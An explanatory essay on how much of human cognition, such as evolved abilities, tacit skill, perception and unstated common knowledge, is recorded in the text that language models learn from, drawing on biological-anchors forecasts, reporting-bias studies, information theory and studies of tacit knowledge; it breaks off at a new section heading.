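# What human-written text fails to record about human cognition

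## Evolution's computation and the idea of inheriting it from text

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, which records only part of what human minds do. People write down findings, stories, complaints and instructions, but rarely how they keep their balance on a staircase or the failed attempts that came before a finished proof. These omissions matter because some researchers think a model can acquire from text, with relatively little computation, abilities that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If an ability leaves little trace in writing, a model may have to acquire it some other way or do without it.

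### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers gather a very large body of mostly human-written text, split it into tokens and start the network with random parameters. At each position in the text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 if that probability was 50 per cent and about 6.6 if it was 1 per cent. The program works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the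 penalty, adjusts them all a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the amount of text at trillions of tokens, more than any person encounters in a lifetime, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Any skill that improves the network's predictions lowers the penalty, even though the penalty doesn't measure truth or usefulness. The skill can have little to do with grammar. For example, a network predicts the total at the bottom of a shop receipt best if it can add.

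Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Some scores are objective, as in mathematics and coding, and others rest on human judgements of quality. The order of the stages matters. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalled in another interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he worked there on agents that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse before there were large language models to build on. Without a language model, such agents press keys aimlessly, hardly ever earn a reward and so learn almost nothing. People who train them now start from a language model. What a model gains at this stage comes from the scores and its own attempts, not directly from human text. This stage may no longer be small. Ilya Sutskever,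 a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that companies now use more computation for it than for pretraining, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that he said he was relying on what people say on Twitter.

Researchers measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The research group Epoch AI puts the figure for Google's later model PaLM at about 2.5 × 10^24. If we accept FLOP as a unit for the firing of neurons, we can put evolution on the same scale.

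### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated evolution's computation as part of a forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she drew up six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. The one that requires the most computation, the evolution anchor, holds that training a transformative system takes as much as nervous systems performed from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Anyone who believes it has to suppose that human engineers have barely improved on natural selection starting from a random net of a few dozen nerve cells.

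Cotra's estimate multiplies a length of time by a rate of computation. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. For the rate, she used nematodes, tiny worms of which some 10^21 are alive at any moment. At 10^4 FLOP per second each, they perform 10^25 FLOP per second together. By her figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for one human brain, the 7 billion humans alive when she wrote performed nearly as much, 7 × 10^24. But for most of the past there were very few humans and probably just as many worms, so she treated the nematode as the average ancestor. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^25 gives about 10^41 FLOP, which she used as her median. (The 2026 retrospective gives 10^45, but Cotra's document has 10^41.) PaLM's training run was 17 orders of magnitude smaller than her median, as Epoch AI observed.

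Cotra regarded the evolution anchor as a high estimate and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent. She put the chance that this much computation or less would be enough, with the methods of 2020, at about 90 per cent. She based this partly on how machine learning had performed on tasks that were under strong natural selection, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation in all its training than evolution used in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

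Cotra also thought evolution used computation wastefully. The size of an animal population depends on what its habitat can support, not on how many animals are needed to find intelligence with the least computation. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a slightly cleverer animal may still drown. Engineers could run smaller populations and test directly for the behaviour they want. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, called the evolution analysis "very conservative" on similar grounds, since machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. Cotra nonetheless left her estimate unchanged, partly because she might have undercounted elsewhere. For instance, she had ignored the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of animals that had hardly any neurons.

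The most problematic omission may be the environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) objected that neurons fire in response to something, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the surroundings as well as the brains. The extra computation could be trivial if a world as crude as the video game Minecraft were enough. If evolution required a planet with a detailed atmosphere, simulating that planet could take many orders of magnitude more computation than everything else. Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the agents inside them, but neither she nor Sempere established how rich an environment has to be before intelligence evolves in it.

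Janvi Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, hoped to extend Sempere's criticism but made little headway. They instead calculated how many FLOP the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could support, first at the efficiency of the human body and then at that of the human brain. This gave upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, a little under Cotra's median. The report is a draft that two people produced in two months, but it suggests that the count of neural computation is not wildly too low. It doesn't settle how much computation the environment would require. It also doesn't resolve a difficulty that Jennifer Lin raised in *Biological anchors external review*. A search needs a space of designs, and nobody knows how to specify one that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could explore efficiently, so 10^41 FLOP is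 not a guaranteed upper bound.

Cotra's forecast dates have held up less well than her account of evolution. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which was about 200 per cent a year, while she had assumed about 30 per cent. Correcting this assumption brings forward the expected arrival of transformative AI but does not change the estimate of how much computation nervous systems performed during evolution.

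For the question of inheritance, the exact evolutionary total matters less than how far it exceeds Cotra's figure for a single lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly the computation needed to turn an infant into a capable adult. The evolutionary total is 10^17 times larger. Infants can learn with so little computation because they do not start from nothing. Cotra suggested that they may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. GPT-3 started from random parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which she equated with about a hundred human lifetimes of experience at reading speed.

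### Text as a shortcut

A developer who could obtain the results of evolution's search would not need to repeat it. Text is written by people, who are products of that search, so a network that learns to predict text may acquire some of what the search found. *Inheritance* here means a model's acquiring, by training on human text, an ability that evolution had to search for. The term applies whatever mechanism the model uses, so a model that can work out from a story what a character wrongly believes would count as having inherited that ability, even if its method had nothing in common with a human reader's.

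Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", which is the best-known label for this idea. He told Patel that developers do not know how to run evolution, so they train networks to imitate people through the documents they put on the internet. This brings a network to a starting point somewhat like the one evolution gives an animal.

Patel objected to the comparison because evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining seems to deliver the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair point, but said pretraining does two things. The network picks up facts, and it also develops internal circuits for general procedures, such as learning from examples in its input. He would happily remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the circuits. The distinction matters because, if evolution mainly provides a way of learning, a model could know nearly everything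 in print and still have inherited little of what evolution gave people.

Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He said that a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a language model starts as random numbers. On his account, some of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining presumably supply what a newborn already has.

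### From genome to page

Selection shapes the genome, the genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain produces behaviour, and a small part of that behaviour is writing. Some of what evolution found can be lost at each step before it reaches a training corpus.

The genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, so it can only steer development. The resulting brain is still well prepared to act and learn. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, describe brains as the outcome of generations of optimisation, with built-in reflexes and innate structure that lets them learn from a few examples. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother minutes after birth. But each brain develops under only one set of circumstances, and what the same genome would have built under others never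 appears.

Behaviour, in turn, reveals only part of what is in the brain. When someone recognises a friend across the street and waves, an onlooker cannot tell from the wave how the brain picked out the face. Similarly, an onlooker can see that a child has learned to tie her shoes, but not what changed in her brain.

Writing records a small and unrepresentative part of human behaviour. People rarely describe routine actions such as walking, chewing and glancing around. Writers leave out what their readers already know, tidy up what they include and sometimes get it wrong. A network trained on text may also fail to learn some of what the text does contain.

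Text also contains material that evolution never produced. Quintin Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture passes on part of what each generation learns within its lifetime, and that this kind of learning is much faster than evolution. People built up their knowledge of chemistry this way. A model's fluency in chemistry is therefore poor evidence of inheritance in the sense above, because much of it reflects what people worked out recently and wrote down on purpose.

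Some people conclude that text leaves out most of evolution's work. Nervous systems spent nearly all of their history perceiving, moving, feeding, escaping and dealing with other animals, without words. Writing is recent, and much of it concerns accomplishments such as mathematics, engineering and logic, which have been refined for a few thousand years, mostly by culture. A forum post, *The soul of the writer*, concludes that language models are a concentrated extract of the least evolutionarily optimised part of the human mind. Even if that is right, estimating how much of evolution's search the models fail to inherit requires further assumptions.

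Others hold that models recover much of what seems to be missing. Anything that regularly shapes what people do will also shape what they write, so a good enough predictor has to account for it even where no sentence mentions it. For example, hardly anyone writes that a dropped cup falls downwards, but in stories the pieces end up on the floor. Such facts are *recoverable*, meaning that a reader or a model can infer them from patterns in text even though no text states them. A training corpus also has a vast number of authors, so some may describe in detail what others leave out. The model doesn't have to reproduce the brain's machinery either, because its developer still avoids evolution's search if the model gains the same ability in a different way.

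The dispute is about particular abilities that text may fail to record. One is tacit knowledge, which people use but do not, or cannot, put into words, such as a baker's sense that the dough is ready. Others are perception and movement, such as smelling a lemon or gripping an egg without breaking it. Motivation and emotion drive most of what people do, but they are recorded largely through people's own accounts of themselves. Finished arguments also leave out their latent steps, the thoughts that led to the writing.

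The remaining candidate is the ability to learn, especially to learn a lot from little data. Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, quotes Sutskever as saying that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If models lack this ability, text may be a poor source of it, because people write about what they have learned and cannot observe the changes in their own brains that made the learning possible.

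## Omitted, distorted or impossible to infer

Readers can sometimes infer a fact that writers omit, such as that a dropped cup fell. Writers also distort facts. Murders are far more common in newspapers than in life, but a reader who knows how editors choose stories can allow for that. The worst case is a fact that has no effect on the text, such as whether a cook hummed while typing out a recipe. Only facts of this kind are impossible for every model that learns from text alone to infer.

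People who list what text lacks often show only that writers omit it. Readers may still be able to infer it from what was written, as a teacher marking arithmetic can sometimes tell from a wrong answer how the pupil reached it.

### Two pupils and one sum

Suppose a teacher asks two pupils for 47 + 38. One adds the units, gets 15, writes 5, carries 1 to the tens and arrives at 85. The other has done the sum before and remembers the total. The teacher sees only the answers and cannot tell which pupil did which. Later, the first pupil forgets to add the carry and writes 75. That mistake is natural for somebody who works column by column and odd for somebody who remembers totals, so it reveals a step that the correct answers did not.

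Brown, Burton and colleagues wrote a computer program to make this sort of inference, described in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977) and in a better-known 1978 paper by Brown and Burton. They broke addition and subtraction into small procedures, such as summing a column or writing a digit, and wrote an average of two or three faulty versions of each. The program ran the faulty versions, singly and in combination, on the problems a pupil had done, and kept the versions and combinations that produced the pupil's answers.

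When one boy added a column that came to more than 9, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. His teacher, who had taught him for much of a school year, thought his arithmetic was random. For a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. His procedure gives 71 for 47 + 38, while dropping the carry gives 75, so a teacher who knew what to look for could tell the two errors apart.

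Correct answers can also hide a fault. Another pupil carried properly but then added the same carry again in later columns. He got 1,345 for 328 + 917, which is 100 too many. But 47 + 38 has no later column in which to repeat the carry, so he would have got 85 like everyone else.

A wrong answer can also have more than one explanation. The group built a game, BUGGY, in which teachers set sums for a computer that imitated a pupil with a hidden fault. When the computer answered 13 to 17 + 5, one team guessed that it was adding the carry to the units digit in the same column, since 7 + 5 is 12 and 1 + 2 is 3. After two more sums they were confident. Their theory predicts 51 for 21 + 39, but the computer answered 15. A pupil who added up every digit in the problem would get both 13 and 15.

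Brown and VanLehn (1980) later made the method stricter in *Repair Theory*. They accepted a fault only if it predicted the exact digits of the pupil's answers across a whole test, and they treated irregular mistakes as slips. A single answer of 75 is weak evidence by this standard. They also found it easy to invent a plausible explanation, and often several, of how a pupil had acquired a fault, so answers can show which procedure a pupil used without showing how the pupil came to use it. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, inferred faulty procedures from answers without a prewritten list. Savi, Deonovic and colleagues still had to allow for several possible causes of the same error in single-digit multiplication.

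Much like the teacher, a language model trained on homework would predict a pupil's next answer best if it worked out the pupil's method. But the BUGGY team could set a new sum when they were unsure of their theory, whereas a model in pretraining has only what people happened to write.

### How much text can reveal

Information theory gives an exact measure of a trace. Let Z be the feature of cognition in question, here the pupil's method, and let T be the text. The mutual information between them is

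I(Z;T) = H(Z) − H(Z|T).

H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about Z before anyone reads the text. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible value of Z. H(Z|T) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading it.

If the teacher thinks at first that the two methods are equally likely, H(Z) is 1 bit. If both methods always lead to 85, the answer leaves her as unsure as before, and I(Z;T) is zero. Suppose instead that a pupil who carries forgets the carry in one sum out of ten, while a pupil who remembers totals never errs. A 75 would then make her certain that the pupil carries, but it appears only one time in twenty, and an 85 barely changes her estimate. On average, one answer supplies about 0.05 bits. Twenty such sums supply about 0.72 bits if the mistakes are independent, because a pupil who carries then has an 88 per cent chance of making at least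 one.

Text T can omit any direct statement of a mental feature Z and still carry any amount of information about it, up to the full entropy H(Z). Distortion need not reduce this information, I(Z;T), either. If a man always claims the opposite of what he feels, a reader who knows his habit can recover his feelings completely. Erratic lying does destroy information. A feature that leaves no trace in the text has I(Z;T) = 0, and most features of human minds presumably fall somewhere between zero and H(Z).

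Processing the text cannot raise the figure. Let M be the trained model, and suppose that everything in it comes from T and from random numbers that have nothing to do with Z. The information that T and M jointly provide about Z divides up in two ways:

I(Z;T,M) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;M|T) = I(Z;M) + I(Z;T|M).

For someone who already has T, the model adds nothing about Z, so I(Z;M|T) is zero. I(Z;T|M) cannot be negative, so I(Z;M) ≤ I(Z;T), which is called the data-processing inequality. A bigger network or a longer training run may bring a model closer to the limit of I(Z;T) but can't take it past that limit.

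The inequality assumes that nothing else enters the model, but in practice developers add photographs, recordings and people's ratings, and the limit then depends on all the data together. They may also build knowledge about minds into the architecture, meaning the way they arrange the network's calculations. An architecture can also help by luck. If it biases a network towards a certain kind of explanation, and that explanation happens to be true of people, the network's output will be correct even where the text contains no information on the matter. The output would have been the same had the truth been different, so the network has gained no information, but it still has the ability.

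When the formula is applied to human minds in general, p(z) has to cover all the ways minds might have been, as far as a learner with random parameters could tell. Two pupils can differ in method, but nearly everyone has roughly the same sense of balance. If p(z) described only variation among people, H(Z) for balance would be close to zero and there would be almost nothing to find out. Nobody knows how to assign the broader probabilities, so I(Z;T) is useful for stating the question but has not been used to measure how much text records about the mind.

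### Reporting bias

The best-documented distortion is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention the unusual and omit the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, and the same phrases with "gallbladder" appeared 17,419 times, though nearly everyone has both.

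For crashes the researchers could compare the words with official figures.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

There were about 7,300 mentions for every plane crash and fewer than one for every two car crashes, though these ratios are rough because the mentions include crashes from other years and countries.

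Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to two habits. Writers say no more than readers need, following a principle of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, so they don't mention that a man has two legs. Writers also choose what interests people, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses lost but not the number of chipmunks. As a result, programs that treated frequency in their data as a guide to the truth made mistakes. Douglas Lenat recalled that Cyc, a large database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had records of famous people from that time.

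Some knowledge goes unstated, perhaps because people evolved to have it from birth or acquire it before they can speak. For example, people know that a solid object keeps its shape and that nobody can grab what is out of reach.

Even so, obvious facts show up in text indirectly. Someone who complains that both legs hurt assumes that people have two. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme proposed extracting knowledge from such sentences, but warned that mentions of planes crashing would still outnumber mentions of planes landing. The crash statistics in the table are also published text, so a model that learns from both the news and the statistics has, in principle, what it needs to correct for the news coverage.

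Shwartz and Choi tested in 2020 whether models correct for reporting bias. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) summarises their result: pretrained models estimated the plausibility of common but unspoken events better than earlier systems had, but overestimated that of very rare ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) distinguishes unlikely events, such as a child biting a dog, from impossible ones, such as a sandwich biting a child. Reporting bias blurs the line between likely and unlikely events because writers dwell on the unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text at all, so models correctly give them low probabilities.

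Colour offers a clean test because writers tend to take an object's typical colour for granted. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of green grass. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) compared the colours of objects with the colours associated with them in text and in models. The models did worst on the objects whose colours were most misreported in text. Models also trained on images did better, but some of the bias remained.

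Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias, which looked like a limit of text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, PaLM and GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects and found that they could overcome some kinds of bias without visual input. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. But they still learned only from text, so the information must have been there and the small models had failed to extract it.

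PaLM and GPT-3 are now old, but repeating the test on a leading model of 2026 would not show what a model can learn from text alone. Such models also train on pictures, and could have learned the colour of a plum from those.

### The octopus and the shallow mirror

The octopus in both titles comes from a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people, A and B, are alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts B off and replies to A itself, and for a while it manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it has no useful advice to give.

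Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system given only the words cannot learn that relation.

One reply is that the octopus has read too little. Two islanders' small talk contains almost nothing about bears, whereas a training corpus contains hunters' memoirs, park rangers' advice and many explanations of levers. In the notation above, I(Z;T) is tiny for the telegraph and might be large for the internet. More text might therefore let the octopus give good advice about the bear, but it would not supply meaning if meaning is a relation to things outside language. Inheritance, though, depends on the advice. An octopus that could reliably save A would have inherited something even if Bender and Koller were right that it understood nothing.

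*AI and the limits of language* (Browning and LeCun, Noema, August 2022) argues that the problem lies in language itself. Every way of representing things keeps some information and drops the rest. Language describes distinct objects, properties and relations well, but it describes irregular shapes, brushwork or a surfer's movements poorly. A musical score differs from a recording, and both differ from being able to play. People can communicate despite these limits because they already share a great deal of wordless understanding, which words only call up. On this view, a language model is like a mirror, which can reflect anything but is only a centimetre thick. The essay concludes that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

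Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that models had an attention span of about a paragraph and could explain long division but not do it. Newer models have neither problem. Text doesn't account for all of this progress, since reinforcement learning and other data helped, but neither failure can have followed from the nature of language.

The argument about the narrow channel is better, but it doesn't justify Browning and LeCun's "never." With so many authors in a corpus, some will supply what others omit, unless all of them leave out the same thing. If no description of surfing records the exact timing of a surfer's shift of weight, a million descriptions give no more information about it than one. The essay shows that much is hard to put into words. For "never" to hold, whole categories of this information must leave too little trace in all writing combined to be inferred,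 and the essay does not establish that. Browning and LeCun say that neural networks excel at exactly this sort of fine-grained information, which implies that a model trained only on text lacks suitable data, not that it is the wrong kind of machine.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, distinguishes command of the rules of language, which even small models have, from the thinking that people combine with it, such as reasoning about causes and about other people. He argues that brains start out with the capacity to model the world, and that language builds on it. As evidence he cites the uneven performance of recent models. OpenAI's o1 did as well as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students in a difficult mathematics contest but could not play noughts and crosses. A year later GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in the same contest but less than 75 per cent in one for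 eight- to ten-year-olds.

It is hard to blame these failures on gaps in the written record. The rules of noughts and crosses have been printed many times, along with the strategy that guarantees at least a draw. If a model trained on this material still plays badly, it has failed to learn a skill that the text describes, which supports Tenenbaum's doubts about how models learn.

### When prediction is harder than writing

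Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, pointed out in 2023 that predicting text can be harder than writing it. His example is a list on which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer chose two primes and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factorise the product to predict the rest of the line. For 3,233, it has to find 53 and 61. No known method would factorise a six-hundred-digit product within a lifetime on existing computers.

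Yudkowsky does not expect models to manage that. He wants to correct the assumption that a system trained on human writing can at best become as clever as the writers. The same asymmetry applies less dramatically to ordinary prose. An angry man writing to his landlord only has to be angry. A model that predicts his letter has to work out from the opening lines how angry he is, what he wants and whether he is about to threaten legal action, and it has to do as much for every other correspondent in the corpus. Similarly, a scientist copies a measurement from an instrument, while the model has to anticipate it. (Finished arguments present a version of the same difficulty, since the reader does not get the latent steps.)

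Training a model to predict text pushes it towards representing whatever lies behind the words, including things the writer never thought about, but only to the extent that those things alter the words, because the training penalty depends only on the text. The data-processing inequality limits how much a model can learn from text, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can extract all the information the text contains. For example, the product of two primes completely determines both factors, but no model can recover them when the numbers are large. Some features of the mind may similarly leave traces in text that are too faint or too tangled for any feasible training run to use.

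### Testing with words alone

If a text-only model lacks something that people have, a written test may not be able to expose it. Trott notes in *Language models and the ineffable* that researchers testing such a model for an ability have to put the question into words and accept an answer in words. They cannot do this for an ability that is truly ineffable. If they can do it, the ability is at least partly expressible in language, and some model could in principle learn to give the right answers from language.

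Trott once expected certain tasks to be impossible for models trained only on text. For example, a reader who learns that a rock smashed into a vase and "it broke" knows that "it" is the vase, and Trott assumed that this drew on experience of rocks and vases. Some text-only models nonetheless responded much as people do. One theory in psychology holds that people understand "Sam kicked the ball" by partly reactivating the brain circuits they use for kicking. If so, any system without such circuits might fail to understand some sentences, but nobody has found a reliable example. Even a perfect performance might come from a shortcut. In the extreme case, which Trott takes from the philosopher Ned Block, a machine looks up every reply in an enormous table.

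He still recommends testing, especially with varied questions to catch shortcuts, but accepts that some uncertainty will remain. The problem he raises is most serious for claims about *how* a model gets its answers. Written tests can tell us more about ability than his argument might suggest, because researchers can get the correct answers from outside text. They can look at a plum and then ask the model in words what colour plums are, as in the studies of colour. If the model keeps getting such questions wrong, a purely verbal test has revealed a gap. The test still can't show whether the text lacked the information or the model missed it, though Liu and colleagues resolved this for some colours with larger models.

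What can be put into words also depends on who is writing. English speakers agree much less on words for smells than on words for things they see. Trott reports that the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights. Text in Jahai might therefore contain information about smell that English text lacks, though hardly any training text is in Jahai. Pain is hard to describe in every language, but doctors have found that patients' choice of words, such as "throbbing" rather than "burning", gives some reliable information about its quality or cause. Faces may be even harder to describe, since most people can recognise thousands but can't describe any of them well enough for a stranger to pick out.

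Trott leaves aside abilities that are plainly not linguistic, such as picking up a cup of coffee, because testing a text-only model for them would be absurd. That is fair in a study of the model, but such abilities are a large part of what evolution produced, and a model could get a perfect score on every written test without having acquired any of them.

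## Tacit skill

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced tacit knowledge with the example of recognising a face, and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". On his account, a person who recognises a face relies on details such as the set of the eyes but attends only to the whole. A pianist who starts watching her own fingers may stumble because she is now attending to something she needs to rely on.

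In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how, such as knowing how to swim, from knowing that, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France. He was attacking the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then obeying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so on that view they would need another rule for consulting the first, and so on without end.

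Ryle distinguished abilities from knowledge of facts, while Polanyi distinguished what people can put into words from what they can't. A child who knows how to do long division may be able to state every step, in which case her ability is not tacit. A nurse may know that a patient is getting worse but be unable to say how they can tell. Polanyi's distinction matters more for a model that learns from text, since text can explain some abilities, as thousands of textbooks do for long division.

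### Why people leave skill unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge according to what stops people from stating it. He calls it relational when the reasons are social, such as when people are keeping a secret or don't realize that a newcomer needs to know something. For example, everyone in an office may know that the printer works only if you lift the paper tray, but nobody thinks to tell the new colleague, even though a note on the printer would solve the problem.

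Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. Collins thinks scientists could in principle write down how a rider balances, but a beginner could not learn to ride just by reading their account.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. A soldier can repeat a salute exactly, but the right way to greet someone depends on who else is present and on what has happened between the two people. The same words and gestures can seem friendly, sarcastic or hostile. Collins sees no way to state this knowledge fully, although he allows that some future genius may find one.

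Most skills involve more than one of these kinds. The kinds feel alike to a learner because learning any of them requires spending time with people who have the skill. Collins says he confused them in his early work, including the study that made him well known.

### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories the technique had come from.

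Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

Secrecy was partly to blame. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles always contain enough to prove that you have done something, but never enough to let others do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

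The builders also did not know which details mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how newcomers read the circuit diagram, put a heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. The laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which worked whether or not anyone understood why. Mounting it there kept the lead short and its inductance low, so the current could rise quickly enough.

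Other details mattered less than people thought. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The study is good evidence that a technical literature can omit what a builder needs, but it does not show that the omitted knowledge cannot be put into words. Collins now thinks a lot of it was relational. The explanation about inductance has since appeared in print, so a language model can learn it. Even in 1974 he knew of one recent article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, although its staff had begun by telephoning the authors. He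 also warned that the field suited his point unusually well, because it was too new for scientists to have learned the necessary skills as students.

Written knowledge may therefore lag behind practice. In another case, Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. But *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial about the same episode, calls the significance of such knowledge moot. If Collins is right, the text available to train a model during those years would have included the Russian results but not everything needed to reproduce them.

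### What experts omit when they explain

Surgeons teaching a trainee also leave out a lot, though unlike the laser builders they have no reason to hold back. To measure how much they omit, Richard Clark, who studies learning at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which an expert goes through a task and answers questions about each decision.

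For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy. The surgeons were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then watched the films and asked each surgeon what they had been thinking. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and, separately, the decision points, such as how hard the surgeon can push without doing harm. They compared both lists with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

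| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) found larger omissions for an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and interviews with three more surgeons helped produce a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. When interviewers asked the experts to recall the procedure, they described 44 per cent of the list without prompting and 66 per cent with it.

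The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, after which the expert no longer has conscious access to parts of it. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in various fields omit critical judgements and decisions. (Experts also misdescribe what they do, which is a separate problem.)

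Both studies are small. The second reference list contained five decisions, so a single one shifts the percentage substantially. In the colonoscopy study, the same three surgeons supplied the lists and took the test, and one analyst did the interviews. Both studies also measured speech, and a textbook writer has more time than a speaker to notice what is missing.

The interviewers could list a step only if some surgeon eventually described it. The percentages therefore measure what experts forget to mention and leave out anything that none of them could express. The complete skill may contain much more unspoken knowledge than these figures suggest.

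Even so, one surgeon may mention what another leaves out. Suppose ten surgeons each independently omit 73 per cent of the decisions. The chance that all ten omit a particular decision is then 0.73^10, or about 4 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because surgeons with similar training are likely to find the same steps automatic. One careful interviewer may therefore uncover more of the missing steps than ten more textbooks would. Once someone publishes the steps found in such interviews, as Sullivan and colleagues did, any model can learn them from the text.

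### Skill on the page and off it

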